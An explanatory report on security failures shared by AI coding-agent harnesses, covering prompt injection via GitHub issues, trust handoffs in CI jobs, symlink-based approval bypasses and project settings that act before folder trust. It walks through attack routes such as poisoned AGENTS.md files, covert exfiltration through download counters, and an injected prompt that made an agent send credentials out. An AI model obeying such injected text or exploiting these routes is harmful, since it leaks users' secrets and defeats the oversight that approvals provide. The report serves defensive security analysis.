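# Security standards for AI agent harnesses across vendors, and the failures the harnesses share

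## What is an agent harness, and what does it protect?

An AI agent is a program that carries out a task for a person, using an AI model to choose the steps. The model is usually a large language model, which reads text and predicts what comes next. The agent harness is the software around the model that assembles the text it reads (its context), provides it with tools, and authorises and executes the actions the model selects. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI are all harnesses for programming work. In 2025 and 2026, security researchers repeatedly found similar flaws in coding harnesses built by competing companies.

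A tool is a function that the harness can run at the model's request, such as reading a file, running a command or searching the web. The model can only write the request, and nothing on the disk changes until the harness acts on it. UT Austin's *Coding agent fundamentals*, a 2026 university course, contrasts this with the common belief that the model runs tools directly. The separation matters for security because every action has to pass through one layer of software, where a check can stop it. Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, describes the harness as a natural control point for that reason.

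The harness also affects how well an agent works. The UT Austin course cites a test in which the software company LangChain raised its agent's score on 89 terminal tasks from 52.8 to 66.5 by changing only the harness. Vendors therefore have a commercial reason to keep rewriting the harness, and any rewrite can move a security check.

People define the harness differently. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, includes "everything between the model and the work", such as permissions, stored state and monitoring. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents in practice* (April 2026) uses the word only for the instructions and guardrails that the model operates under, and lists tools and the surrounding environment as separate components. The wider definition is more useful for security, because a flaw in how software authorises or executes an action can cause harm regardless of the model's instructions.

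### One bug report, followed through the loop

Suppose a volunteer maintains a small open-source search program. The code is in a public repository, which stores the project's files and their history online and lets anyone file an issue (a bug report). A stranger files an issue saying that the program crashes when the search box is empty. The maintainer starts an agent in the project's folder and tells it to read the issue and fix the bug. That folder is the agent's workspace, where it is supposed to work.

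Nobody in this story means any harm, but the job still crosses several trust boundaries, points where data or control passes between parties with different authority and something should check it. Following the harness loop reveals these boundaries. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) divides the loop into five stages: the harness assembles the context, the model plans an action, the harness authorises it, the harness executes it, and the result goes back into the context.

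The harness starts by assembling the context. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the list of items that OpenAI's harness, Codex, sends to the model: general instructions, definitions of the available tools, a description of the file and network limits, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and last the user's message. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, in decreasing order of priority) that indicates how much weight the model should give it. Harnesses commonly read some standing instructions from a file in the repository. This is already a trust boundary, because anyone who can get a change into the repository can write part of what the model reads as guidance.

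Next, in the planning step, the model returns either a final answer or a tool call, in this case a call to read the issue. Once the harness fetches the issue, a stranger's text is in the same context as the maintainer's. Most of the trouble starts at this boundary. As Bolin explains, Codex resends the earlier messages and tool results to the model with each new request, so the issue text keeps influencing later steps until the conversation ends or the harness condenses it.

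After reading the report, the model outputs requests to search the code, edit a file and run the tests. Authorisation happens when each request passes from the model, which has no authority of its own, to the harness, which acts with the maintainer's authority. The harness may show an approval prompt, which asks a person to confirm the action before it goes ahead, or run in an auto-approve mode, which carries out some or all actions without asking. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code's manual mode runs a built-in set of read-only commands without a prompt, while edits, tests and other commands wait for the user's approval.

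The operating system takes over at execution. In the UT Austin course's example, a repair much like this one, a single prompt starts six separate processes that search the code, run tests and check the result. The tests are code from the repository, and without further limits they run with the ordinary permissions of the maintainer's account, which may allow access to private keys and unrelated projects.

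A sandbox supplies the further limits by restricting which files, programs and networks the agent's actions can reach. In OpenAI's Codex, the sandbox mode sets what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy sets when it must stop and ask. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, by default Codex has no network access, and on a user's own machine the operating system typically confines it to the workspace.

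Without a sandbox, a workspace restricts an agent less than the name suggests. In manual mode, Claude Code enforces the folder boundary only by asking the user for approval, and Anthropic warns that an approved shell command can still write anywhere the user's account can.

Many harnesses connect to outside tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol for AI applications. If the maintainer's agent uses an MCP server, say to look up related reports in another system, software that somebody else wrote handles the request. Codex's sandbox covers only the shell tool that Codex provides; as Bolin notes, MCP tools have to enforce their own guardrails.

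Then the result goes back into the context and the loop starts again. Test output, error messages, web pages and MCP replies all arrive as text that the maintainer did not write, and vetting a tool does not check the text it returns. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) gives the example of a GitHub connector that passes every malware check and still loads a poisoned project description directly into the model's context.

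When the tests pass, the model stops calling tools and writes its closing message. The agent may also open a pull request, a proposed change to the repository, with a summary of what it did. This is the last boundary, where text from the maintainer's machine becomes public. If the summary quotes a log that contains a password, it exposes the password.

### Prompt injection, and what remains to stop it

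If a malicious stranger adds an instruction for the agent to the bug report, and the model follows it as though the maintainer had written it, that is prompt injection. The Frontier Model Forum traces this weakness to the lack of a clear separation between trusted instructions and untrusted data, since both reach the model as text. Roles and training push the model towards the right priorities, but they do not enforce that separation.

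The hostile bug report is an indirect injection because the text arrives through material that the agent reads while working. In a direct injection, the text arrives in the user's own message. Zhu and colleagues cite an actual case of indirect injection, in which text in issue titles led an agent to run shell commands in a copy of the workflow that Cline, an open-source coding agent, used to sort its incoming issues.

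Better models have made the problem much smaller but haven't eliminated it. Anthropic reported that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, attackers had a success rate of roughly 0.1% against its Claude Opus 4.7 model on a single attempt. After 100 attempts, with the attacker adapting each time, the rate was around 5 to 6%. The second figure seems more relevant to a public issue tracker, because a stranger can keep filing issues.

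Model-level defences also have little to detect when an instruction appears to come from the right person. In a February 2026 exercise that Anthropic ran on its own staff, a researcher persuaded an employee to paste a prompt into Claude Code. Among ordinary setup steps, the prompt asked the agent to read cloud credentials and send them to an outside address, which it did in 24 of 25 repeated runs. Nothing about the request looked anomalous because it came from the user. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have stopped the attack, either a block on the outgoing traffic or a file boundary that kept the credentials out of reach.

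Another safeguard is a person who reviews each action before it runs, but vendors are increasingly giving that job to models. Claude Code now starts terminal sessions in auto mode, where a second model reviews actions in the user's place. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, in which a reviewer agent judges requests to go beyond the sandbox. Because these reviewers are also models, they make bad actions less likely but don't rule them out.

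A continuous integration (CI) workflow is an automated job that runs when someone submits code, an issue or a request to a repository, and there may be nobody watching it. Such jobs often hold secrets, such as the keys that let a project publish new releases. If the bug-fixing agent runs in one, it will read the stranger's report, act on it and post a reply while the maintainer is asleep. The agent then has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. The Frontier Model Forum warns that this combination, which practitioners call the "lethal trifecta", sharply raises the risk that an attacker gets at private data.

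In this situation, the harness becomes the security boundary. The model will probably refuse a hostile instruction, but nobody can guarantee that, and no person is watching. If the model obeys the stranger's text, only the harness's rules about which commands run, which files they reach and where the output goes protect the project's keys. Those rules can be deterministic, so a blocked network connection stays blocked however persuasive the text was. If the rules are wrong, the harness will carry out the harmful action with full authority.

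### What vendors promise, and how they count failures

What a harness protects depends on where it runs. On the claude.ai website, Claude runs code on Anthropic's servers, where Anthropic says it aims to protect its own infrastructure and keep customers isolated from one another. Claude Code runs on the user's computer, so the user's files, credentials and network are at risk. In a CI workflow, everyone who later installs the software is also at risk.

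A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-54316, which eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* lists for Claude Code. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates a vulnerability's severity from 0 to 10, and a 2026 advisory for Gemini CLI has a score of 10.0. Both systems cover individual flaws in individual products, so when several vendors independently make the same mistake, it gets separate CVE identifiers with nothing to link them.

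### Standard, guidance or shared understanding

Vendors could respond to such a common mistake with a formal standard, voluntary guidance or shared understanding. A formal standard is a published specification with binding requirements and a way to judge whether a product meets them, typically a conformance test that anyone can repeat and that ends in a pass or a fail. The requirements can be binding even if no law compels vendors to meet them. For example, a company can choose whether to seek certification under ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, but it must satisfy an auditor to get the certificate. Voluntary guidance consists of published recommendations that no one has to follow, such as the Frontier Model Forum's brief. Shared understanding, the least formal of the three, is common knowledge among vendors of how harnesses fail. It has no binding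 requirements and may not be set out in any single document.

Suppose the lesson of the bug report is that a harness should check output again before publishing it. Under a shared understanding, engineers at each company would know about the danger and design around it as they see fit. Guidance would put the recommendation in writing. Under a standard, a tester would plant a fake secret in the workspace, run the agent on a hostile issue, and fail the product if the secret appeared in the public reply.

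People also call MCP an open standard, which can cause confusion. It specifies how applications and tools connect. Anthropic, which created MCP and later gave it to the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, argues that open protocols let designers build security properties in once instead of patching each deployment. That may be right, but the Frontier Model Forum notes that the security of such controls also depends on how carefully developers implement them, so two products can both implement MCP correctly and still differ greatly in safety. Anthropic also conceded in April 2026 that the field had no rigorous, standardised way to compare how well agent systems resist prompt injection. Companies ran their own tests by their own methods, and no independent party verified them.

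Elad Meged, a founding engineer at Novee Security, builds AI agents for automated penetration testing (attacking a system with permission to find its weaknesses). He tested coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, and in all three he found safety decisions that looked sound individually but failed in combination. In July 2026, in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets*, he said that the repetition suggested "a shared architectural assumption" across the industry. He left the choice between these remedies open, saying that the problem might require a formal standard or "just a shared understanding of the failure mode", but that the vendors would have to talk to one another either way.

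His evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. One researcher applied his own techniques to three vendors, and someone who is good at finding a particular kind of flaw will tend to find that kind. But he tested the vendors' own repositories in their default configurations, which makes it hard to blame careless customers. His statement also combines a claim about causes with a question about remedies, and the claim doesn't settle the question. Vendors might share a faulty assumption and each be able to correct it alone once they see it. Or the flaws might have separate causes and only look alike, in which case a standard written around one of them would do little for the rest.

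## What goes wrong when one stage trusts another's safety check?

Meged presented his attacks on the three vendors' CI workflows in full at the Black Hat USA security conference on 5 August 2026, in a talk that Straiker lists as *Trusted Enough to Run*. Novee's own post, which Mynavi News cites, is titled *If You Run These Automations, You're Exposed Too*. In all three workflows, a stranger's issue could reach the agent, and nobody approved the agent's actions as it worked.

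"Default configuration" means something slightly different for each vendor. For Anthropic, Meged attacked the permissions that Claude Code's GitHub job grants by default. For Google, he used the settings that its documentation recommends for jobs that handle untrusted input, according to Help Net Security. OpenAI also used its default sandbox, but within a two-stage job it had built for its own repository, so customers would be exposed only if they built something similar.

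The attacks also differed in what they let an attacker do. Security Arsenal's *Claude Code & Gemini CLI Prompt-Injection Attack* (2026) reports that someone with no privileges in the repository could run code on Anthropic's and Google's runners, the machines that execute CI jobs. At OpenAI, an attacker who also had no privileges could hijack the agent's next run. For Claude Code, SC Media lists exposed API tokens and changes to the repository among the possible results. The attack on Google could have spread furthest, because an attacker with a stolen token could have altered Gemini CLI's own code and put every organisation that installed the altered version at risk.

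### Anthropic: safe text, safe commands, safe websites

Claude Code's GitHub job has two modes. In agent mode, the customer writes the prompt and chooses the tools. In tag mode, someone mentions Claude in an issue, and Anthropic's defaults determine what the agent may do. Meged targeted tag mode because Anthropic had made those choices itself. Nobody was present to approve each step, so Anthropic had to approve some by default, including file edits and a few commands in git, the program that records changes to code.

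Anthropic's engineers knew that this was risky and put 23 checks in front of those commands. The checks examined the text of a command for the usual ways of hiding a second command inside it, and Meged found them thorough at this. But git has an option whose value is the name of a program to run. The checks treated the value as harmless text, and git started the program. An attacker could therefore run code on the runner and take every secret in the workflow. Anthropic had assumed that the checks could detect a dangerous effect from a command's text, which is true only if they account for what every option of every approved program does. The fix replaced general shell access with a short allowlist of what the agent may run.

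Meged also found a mismatch between two command lists in Claude Code. Claude Code ran the more than 40 commands on the first list without asking because it considered them read-only. A second, shorter list named the reading commands that had to stay inside the workspace. Some commands were on the first list but not the second, so they could read any file on the machine without a prompt.

Anthropic first replied that this fell outside its threat model, a vendor's statement of which attackers and failures its product should withstand. It said it had never intended the workspace limit on those commands as a security barrier, but would be interested in a way to steal data. Meged then found that a reporting option copied every tool result into the job's published summary, including any secret the agent had read. Anthropic fixed that leak but did not change the file reading.

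That left an agent that could read secrets but had no obvious way to send them anywhere. But Claude Code's web-fetching tool skipped the permission check for about 98 hosts, including documentation sites and software registries, so that agents could look things up unattended. The hosts wouldn't accept uploaded data and the tool didn't follow redirects to other sites, which gave some reason to presume that nothing could leave this way.

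One of the hosts was Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish AI models and where public counters show how often people download them. Requesting a file raises a counter, so an attacker who controlled the files could work out a secret from the pattern of requests, without the agent ever contacting the attacker's own server. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), the official record for CVE-2026-54316, attributes the flaw to approving a whole host, which also approved any page on it, including an attacker's. The approval also overrode the operator's tool restrictions. The flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. GitLab's *CVE-2026-54316* (2026) reproduces Anthropic's advisory under the date 17 June.

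MITRE's record rates the flaw's severity at 6.0 (medium) under CVSS version 4, while Wiz's *CVE-2026-54316* also lists 9.1 (critical) under version 3.1. The version 4 rating takes into account that the attack needs certain conditions. One condition in the record is that the attacker must get untrusted text into the agent's context. Anyone with an account can do that on a public issue tracker, so the lower score probably understates the danger for the jobs that Meged tested. However, the US cybersecurity agency CISA noted no known exploitation when the record came out.

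Other researchers found uneven protection in the same GitHub job. Microsoft (2026) found that the job could expose workflow secrets when the agent read untrusted issues or comments. Anthropic had removed secrets from the environment of shell commands, but the separate file-reading tool lacked that protection and could still read them. Anthropic then blocked access to the sensitive system files. GMO Flatt Security found that tag mode checked whether the account triggering the job belonged to a human user, but agent mode did not. The Next Web's *A single GitHub issue could have hijacked Anthropic's own Claude Code action* explains how that gap could have led to write access to the repository of the job itself, which thousands of projects rely on.

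For Anthropic, at least, three separate teams found places where a protection covered one route but left a neighbouring one open. These findings partly address the concern that Meged saw this kind of flaw everywhere because he was looking for it.

### Google: hidden secrets and an allowlist that did nothing

Google used Gemini CLI to sort the issues in its own repository, and the job started whenever any GitHub user opened one. It ran in auto-approve mode because unattended jobs need some form of automatic approval. Google relied on two protections to make that safe.

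One safety check was meant to keep the workflow's secrets away from the agent. The secrets were in environment variables, named values that the operating system passes to a program when it starts. Gemini CLI's main process kept the full set and ran the agent's commands in a child process, which received a copy without the secrets. A developer who listed the child's variables would have found no secrets, and the design would have looked sound. But both processes ran on the same machine, and nothing prevented the child from inspecting the parent, which still held the secrets.

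The other protection was an allowlist, which in this workflow permitted little more than printing text and viewing an issue. OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026), which reproduces Google's advisory, explains why it failed. In auto-approve mode, Gemini CLI ignored the list's finer details, so an entry that permitted one harmless shell command permitted every shell command. Meged found that the harness checked the entry when it registered the tool but did not restrict what ran later. Google recommended a strict allowlist for jobs that sort strangers' issues, but operators who followed this advice got a setting that appeared to restrict the agent and had no effect.

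The advisory with the 10.0 score also describes a related flaw, in which unattended runs automatically trusted the configuration files in their workspace, even when a stranger had supplied the contents. The advisory is dated 24 April 2026 and credits Meged and Dan Lisichkin of Pillar Security. Corgea's *Gemini CLI* links the advisory to CVE-2026-12537.

### OpenAI: two stages in one folder

OpenAI's job was the most carefully designed of the three. It ran Codex twice on each incoming issue. The first run, which had no credentials and was tightly restricted, read the untrusted text and classified it. Ordinary code, with no model involved, then checked the classification before the second run used a GitHub token to apply a label.

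But both runs used the same workspace. At the start of every run, Codex loads a file called AGENTS.md, which holds a project's standing instructions. The sandbox's list of protected paths didn't include that file. If the first run wrote to it, the second would load the attacker's text as project guidance and act on it with the token. The check between the runs passed because the classification was fine.

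OpenAI had foreseen this danger for git hooks, which are scripts that git runs automatically. Codex's sandbox protected them because an agent that can write one can cause something to happen later with a person's full authority. An agent that can write to AGENTS.md can do the same through the model that reads it. Mynavi News attributes the flaw to a mistake in the rules that mark files as read-only. AGENTS.md was missing from those rules, but the omission mattered only because OpenAI had chosen to let a trusted run inherit a folder from an untrusted one.

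Pillar Security reported a close parallel at Google in August 2026. According to Hyrax (2026), the repository for Google's adk-python ran low-privileged agents that outside contributors could reach and high-privileged agents that only maintainers were meant to use. Instructions planted in a pull request could make a low-privileged agent pass a prompt to a high-privileged one, which exposed a token. The attack didn't require a shared instruction file because one agent could prompt the other directly.

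### A decision made in one place and used in another

These cases share what Meged calls a trust handoff, in which one part of a system makes a safety decision and another part relies on it without a fresh check. This is dangerous when the second part has more authority than the decision allowed for. Claude Code's "read-only" label was accurate in that the commands changed nothing, but it became dangerous when a component that published results relied on it, because reading a secret and posting it in public is a leak. Meged told Help Net Security that prompt injection is "just the delivery mechanism", and that someone who watches only the prompts will miss the step where one safe decision becomes the basis for the next.

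His remedy is to validate trust again at the point of use. In the Hugging Face case, the fetching tool would have checked who controlled the particular page as well as whether the host was on a list. In OpenAI's job, the second run would have treated the instruction file as untrusted until there was evidence otherwise. He suggests that teams already running these agents audit them by finding every place where the harness marks something as safe, then following the output or stored file to whatever uses it next. *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* (Witts, 2026) quotes his shorter version of the advice, "Read the defaults, not the documentation."

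Some of the flaws fit the handoff pattern better than others. OpenAI's shared folder and Anthropic's published report fit it exactly. Google's allowlist fits loosely, because the harness never applied the rule when it ran a command, which is closer to a missing check than to an outdated one. The git flaw is different because two programs interpreted the same text differently, and a second check that examined the text in the same way would have passed it again.

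A later check helps only if it evaluates an action's effect in the new setting, which can be hard. In the Hugging Face leak, each request looked like an ordinary download, so the harness could not have judged it properly without tracking that the agent had already read a secret. Keeping the secret off the machine or cutting the network connection would be simpler and probably more dependable. The pattern these failures share is therefore most useful for deciding where to look for weaknesses.

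### Patches, a new trust model and separate jobs

The vendors fixed these flaws in quite different ways. Anthropic issued three patches over about three months for the flaws Meged reported. Each patch fixed its flaw, and most users' workflows could presumably continue unchanged. But each patch also showed where Anthropic now drew the line between safe and unsafe, and Meged told Help Net Security that he knew from this exactly where to look next. Witts reports that Anthropic has since added new security capabilities to Claude Code.

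Google changed how every unattended run of Gemini CLI works, accepting that this would break some customers' workflows. Since version 0.39.1, the harness applies the allowlist in auto-approve mode too, and it loads a workspace's settings only after the operator has marked the folder as trusted. The GitHub job fetches the latest version of Gemini CLI unless a customer has pinned an older one, so most users got the change without having to do anything.

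The allowlist change is the kind of repair Meged asks for, since the check now takes effect when the command runs. The folder change is weaker than it looks, because the harness now depends on the operator's label instead of its own. According to the advisory, operators whose jobs handle untrusted input should review Google's hardening guidance and then set the same variable that operators with trusted input set, so the harness can't distinguish a hardened workflow from a careless one. The advisory also doesn't mention the child process that could inspect its parent, so it gives no assurance about that half of Meged's attack.

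OpenAI split its job in two, gave each half a separate copy of the repository and made the sandbox read-only. This removes the handoff, so the trusted stage inherits no files that need checking again. It seems the most robust of the three repairs, but it protects only one workflow in one repository. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, reports the researchers' warning that organisations with similar multi-stage workflows may still be vulnerable.

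Accounts differ on what OpenAI did for those organisations. Meged said in his talk that OpenAI had added AGENTS.md to the protected files, but Underhill reports that OpenAI documented the file as an untrusted input. Protecting the file in the sandbox would block the write in every workflow, while documentation helps only customers who read it and redesign their workflows.

### What a bounty pays for

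Anthropic paid Meged a bounty, a reward for reporting a vulnerability, in each round. He thinks the company was right to pay and treated him well. He also says its fixes weren't lazy, since the pipeline had dozens of checks and his attacks got harder to detect each time. But he objects that a bounty puts a price on one specific bug, so a vendor can pay generously again and again and still treat every report as an isolated event. When the same researcher keeps breaking the same part of the design in new ways, he says, each payment sends a "perverse signal" that the matter is closed.

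The public record partly supports this. Mynavi News counts three flaws in Claude Code and links one of them, the Hugging Face leak, to a CVE. A customer who looked up that CVE would learn about an overly broad list of websites, but not about the earlier attack that ran code on the runner, or the file reading that Anthropic had left in place and that supplied the data that leaked.

Meged prefers Google's approach because Google called its change an "Update to the Trust Model," identifying the problem as structural. The advisory's published title instead refers to bypasses of workspace trust and tool allowlisting, but its text describes the update as a change in how unattended runs handle trust.

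Google's example also weakens the case against bounties, though. The advisory thanks both researchers for reporting through Google's Vulnerability Rewards Program, and the design changed as a result, so bounties don't have to hide a structural fault. Anthropic's response to GMO Flatt Security's report also supports this. According to The Next Web, Anthropic fixed the core flaw within four days, paid $4,800, and kept hardening the job through the spring. The problem Meged objects to arises after the payment, if nobody at the vendor is responsible for comparing the new report with previous ones.

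## Do user approval and trusted folders protect the user?

Nobody was there to approve the agent's actions in the CI attacks, but on a developer's own machine somebody usually is. Vendors rely on that person to confirm at the start that they trust the folder, and then to approve individual edits and commands. These approvals protect the user only if the user understands and intends everything the harness allows after a "yes".

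### A file name that leads elsewhere

A symbolic link, or symlink, is a file system entry that redirects to another file, which can be anywhere on the machine. Attackers have abused links since the early days of Unix, and the usual defence is to work out the real destination before writing. In February 2026, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz tried a symlink attack on an AI coding assistant and were surprised when it worked. They then tested others, and Wiz's *GhostApproval*, published on 8 July, reports variations of the flaw in six products.

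A hostile repository can contain a symbolic link that is named like an ordinary settings file but points to a sensitive file outside the workspace, such as the one that controls who may log in to the machine. An agent that tries to edit the settings file changes the sensitive file instead, and the attacker may gain lasting access. The harnesses' designers assumed that a path inside the workspace always leads to a file inside the workspace. Where the harness asked for approval, they also assumed that a user who approves a file name knows which file will change.

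The clearest example is Wiz's test of Claude Code. The model's reasoning correctly described the file as a link to Claude's own settings, but the user never saw that description. The approval prompt read only, "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Detecting the link shouldn't have depended on the model anyway, because ordinary code can resolve a link before the prompt appears and get the same result every time.

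Cursor and Google's Antigravity also showed the link's name instead of its target. The other three products didn't wait for approval before writing the file. Amazon Q Developer wrote it and then offered an Undo button. Windsurf wrote it before the Accept and Reject buttons appeared. Augment didn't ask for approval at any point, even to read files. When asked about cloud keys in the project, it followed a link to a dummy credentials file elsewhere on the machine and displayed the contents in the chat. An Undo button is fine for a bad edit to code, but if the write immediately lets an attacker log in, the attacker may do so before the user clicks Undo.

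Wiz recommends that harnesses resolve links before they show a prompt, warn when the real target is outside the workspace, and write nothing until the user approves. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw in the wild.

The table below gives Wiz's severity ratings and each vendor's response as of July 2026. The two numerical scores come from OSV's *CVE-2026-12958* (2026) and MITRE's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via symlink and failed path canonicalization* (2026).

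| Product (vendor) | What the user saw | Severity | CVE | Response and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Q Developer (AWS) | An Undo button after the write | High (8.5) | CVE-2026-12958 | AWS deployed a fix on 27 May, in language server 1.69.0 |
| Antigravity (Google) | A prompt with the link's name | Critical | Pending | Google deployed a fix on 22 May |
| Cursor (Cursor) | A preview of the edit under the link's name | Critical (9.3) | CVE-2026-50549, according to Wiz | Version 3.0 contains the fix |
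| Augment (Augment) | No prompt | Critical | None | Augment acknowledged the report in February; no fix by 8 July |
| Windsurf (Cognition) | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | Critical | None | Cognition acknowledged the report on 23 June; no fix by 8 July |
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | A prompt with the link's name | Disputed | None | Anthropic rejected the report; by version 2.1.173 the prompt warned about links |

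### Two reports, one CVE

A second research team also claims the CVE in the Cursor entry. *DuneSlide* (Ravia, 2026), published a week before Wiz's report, describes two flaws that Cato AI Labs found in Cursor and identifies one as CVE-2026-50549.

Wiz and Ravia differ on what goes wrong. In Wiz's account, Cursor shows a preview under the link's name, the user clicks Accept, and Cursor writes to the hidden target. In Ravia's account, Cursor tries to resolve the link and, if it can't, uses the link's own path. That path is inside the workspace, so Cursor writes without asking for approval.

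MITRE's record closely matches Ravia's account. It describes the fallback and the missing approval, but not a misleading preview. Ravia's team also reported first, on 19 February, eight days before Wiz. The record names no finder, but Cursor's advisory for the other flaw, CVE-2026-50548, credits Cato AI Labs, according to CERT-Renater's *Cursor Desktop sandbox escape via agent-controlled working directory* (2026). The shared identifier therefore most likely describes Cato's finding. Cursor may have filed Wiz's report under it because both attacks follow a link out of the workspace, but a customer who looks up the CVE will learn only about the fallback.

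Wiz and Ravia also give different dates for Cursor's fix. Wiz says 5 June, while Ravia says the fix was already in version 3.0, which Cursor released on 2 April. Wiz's date probably refers to the CVE identifiers, which Ravia says came through on 5 June.

Replacing approval with a sandbox can fail, as CVE-2026-50548 shows. Cursor had started running terminal commands in a sandbox without asking, partly to spare users from constant prompts. The sandbox let each command write to its working folder, and the agent could choose that folder. Cursor had assumed the agent would choose a folder within the project, but injected text could lead it to choose one outside. An attacker could then disable the sandbox for later commands. Since Cursor 3.0, the agent's choice of folder no longer determines where a command may write.

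Cursor initially rejected both of Cato's reports because its threat model didn't cover misuse of MCP servers, one way the hostile text could arrive. Ravia's team appealed to Cursor's security staff, who reopened the case, and both flaws eventually received critical ratings.

### SymJack and the command-line agents

Wiz mostly tested assistants built into code editors. Adversa AI's *SymJack* (26 May 2026) describes a related flaw in six agents that run in a terminal: Claude Code, Gemini CLI (and the related Antigravity CLI), Cursor's command-line agent, GitHub's Copilot CLI, xAI's Grok Build and OpenAI's Codex CLI. The user approves a command that appears to copy a video file. The destination is a link to the agent's configuration, so the copy changes which programs the agent starts, and the attacker's program runs the next time the user launches the agent.

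The harnesses' warnings about changes to sensitive files covered only the built-in editing tools, so a copy made through the shell bypassed them. Microsoft had found a similar gap in Claude Code's GitHub job.

Adversa AI traces the flaw to four design choices that all the vendors made. Each harness accepts a repository's instruction file as trusted guidance, gives the agent a shell alongside its guarded editing tools, shows the text of a shell command in the approval prompt instead of the command's effect, and starts the MCP servers named in its configuration when it launches. Adversa AI argues that any agent built this way is exposed, including future ones. That's a reasonable inference given that all six harnesses had the flaw, though the researchers had to adapt the attack for Cursor. Its agent asks before it starts a project's MCP servers, so they targeted the user's global configuration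 instead.

Google and OpenAI declined Adversa AI's report because the user had explicitly approved the command. Cursor closed it as a duplicate of an earlier report about links, and GitHub and xAI had not replied by publication. Google's answer seems inconsistent with its response to Wiz, since four days earlier it had deployed a fix for an Antigravity prompt that hid a link's target. Perhaps Google treated the two reports differently because Wiz's attack used the agent's editing tool, while Adversa AI's used a shell command that the user could read in full. The command's text was accurate, but nobody could tell from it where the file would end up.

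### Who is responsible for a misleading prompt?

Anthropic answered Wiz within a day, saying the case "falls outside our current threat model" because the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder and then approved the edit. Wiz replied in its post that informed consent requires accurate information, and that consent is "formally present but substantively empty" if the prompt names one file and the harness writes to another.

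Anthropic is right that a threat model has to stop somewhere. A person who trusts a hostile repository and runs its tests has already run the attacker's code, and a more accurate file name in a later prompt won't undo that. But Anthropic does treat at least one attack that uses links as a vulnerability. Vulners' *GHSA-VP62-R36R-9XQP Claude Code* reproduces an advisory about a flaw that let programs inside Claude Code's sandbox create links that led Claude Code to write outside the workspace. Anthropic seems to take responsibility when its sandbox should have prevented the attack, but not when a person gave approval.

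Claude Code asks the user to approve individual edits because trusting the folder isn't enough, so the edit prompt should name the right file. The file at risk was also outside the folder the user had trusted. Wiz has the better argument here, and the fix would take little work. Wiz's claim that most vendors treated the flaw as a vulnerability and fixed it is weaker, since three of the six had done so and two had taken no public position.

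Claude Code did change, though Wiz and Anthropic disagree about when. Wiz lists version 2.1.42 as affected and says that versions from 2.1.173 resolve links and warn the user before writing to sensitive files. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that an internal review had led it to ship the warning in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* also reports Anthropic's claim that its mitigations came first. If Anthropic is right, version 2.1.42 should already have had the warning, and neither company explains why Wiz saw a prompt without it. The early warning may have covered only some kinds of targets.

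Adversa AI's tests make a gradual change plausible. Version 2.1.128 gave no warning when a shell copy changed the project's configuration, and version 2.1.129 did. The fix was partial, however. For one configuration file, the warning showed the link instead of its target, and for a private login key, the only hint was in a secondary option that a hurried user could miss. Anthropic had rejected this report too, citing a rule in its bounty program that excludes links used to get around permission prompts. Adversa AI thinks that rule covers developers' own shortcuts, not links planted by an attacker, but concedes that both readings are defensible. Customers have a better prompt, but no CVE that identifies which version they need.

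### What does trusting a folder permit?

Anthropic's defence depends on the prompt Claude Code shows at the start of a session. Security company Check Point found that the harness could act on a repository's contents before the user had answered the prompt. *Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) disclosed three flaws on 25 February, after Anthropic had fixed them all. Each involved the project settings file, which teams keep in the repository to share a configuration. Anyone who can change the repository can also change that file.

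The most direct failure, CVE-2025-59536, involved MCP servers. Starting one on the user's machine means running a program, so Claude Code was meant to ask first. But a project's settings could approve the project's own servers in advance. Claude Code read that approval from the repository and started the program before the user had answered the trust question, so the repository's author could approve the program in the user's place. Since Anthropic's fix in September 2025, Claude Code starts the servers only after the user approves them, whatever the settings file contains.

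Another setting controlled where Claude Code sent its requests to the model. Claude Code sent several requests before the user had answered the trust question, and each contained the user's API key, the credential that identifies and bills the account. A hostile project could therefore use the setting to collect the key even from a user who was about to refuse (CVE-2026-21852). Developers on a team can share a storage area on Anthropic's servers, and any one of their keys opens it, so a stolen key could harm the whole team. In December 2025 Anthropic changed Claude Code to make no network requests until the user confirms that they trust the project.

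In these two cases Anthropic had treated reading the configuration as harmless preparation. But some of the settings could start programs or redirect credentials, and the user's decision came too late to prevent either.

The third flaw concerned hooks, commands that the harness runs automatically at fixed moments, such as the start of a session. A project's hooks ran only after the user had accepted the folder. But the dialog said that Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so the researchers expected it to ask again before running the hooks, and it didn't. Anthropic responded in August 2025 with a clearer warning. The Hacker News (2026) gives both this flaw and the MCP flaw a severity of 8.7, but lists a CVE only for the MCP flaw.

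Making a warning clearer is a weaker fix than changing the order of steps, because a later version can remove the warning. According to Adversa AI, by May 2026 newer versions of Claude Code had dropped the earlier warning about MCP servers from their trust dialog.

Vendors also disagree about what a user accepts by trusting a folder. In *The Repo Ran First*, Gabay (2026) compared four coding agents in June. In Claude Code and Gemini CLI, trusting a folder also lets its start-up hooks run without another prompt. Codex asks separately about each new hook and can show the user the command. Opencode loads a project's plugins as it starts, so opening it in a hostile folder can run the attacker's code. Google told Gabay that Gemini CLI was working as intended, and Gabay describes the problem as a powerful feature without proper guardrails, not as a vulnerability.

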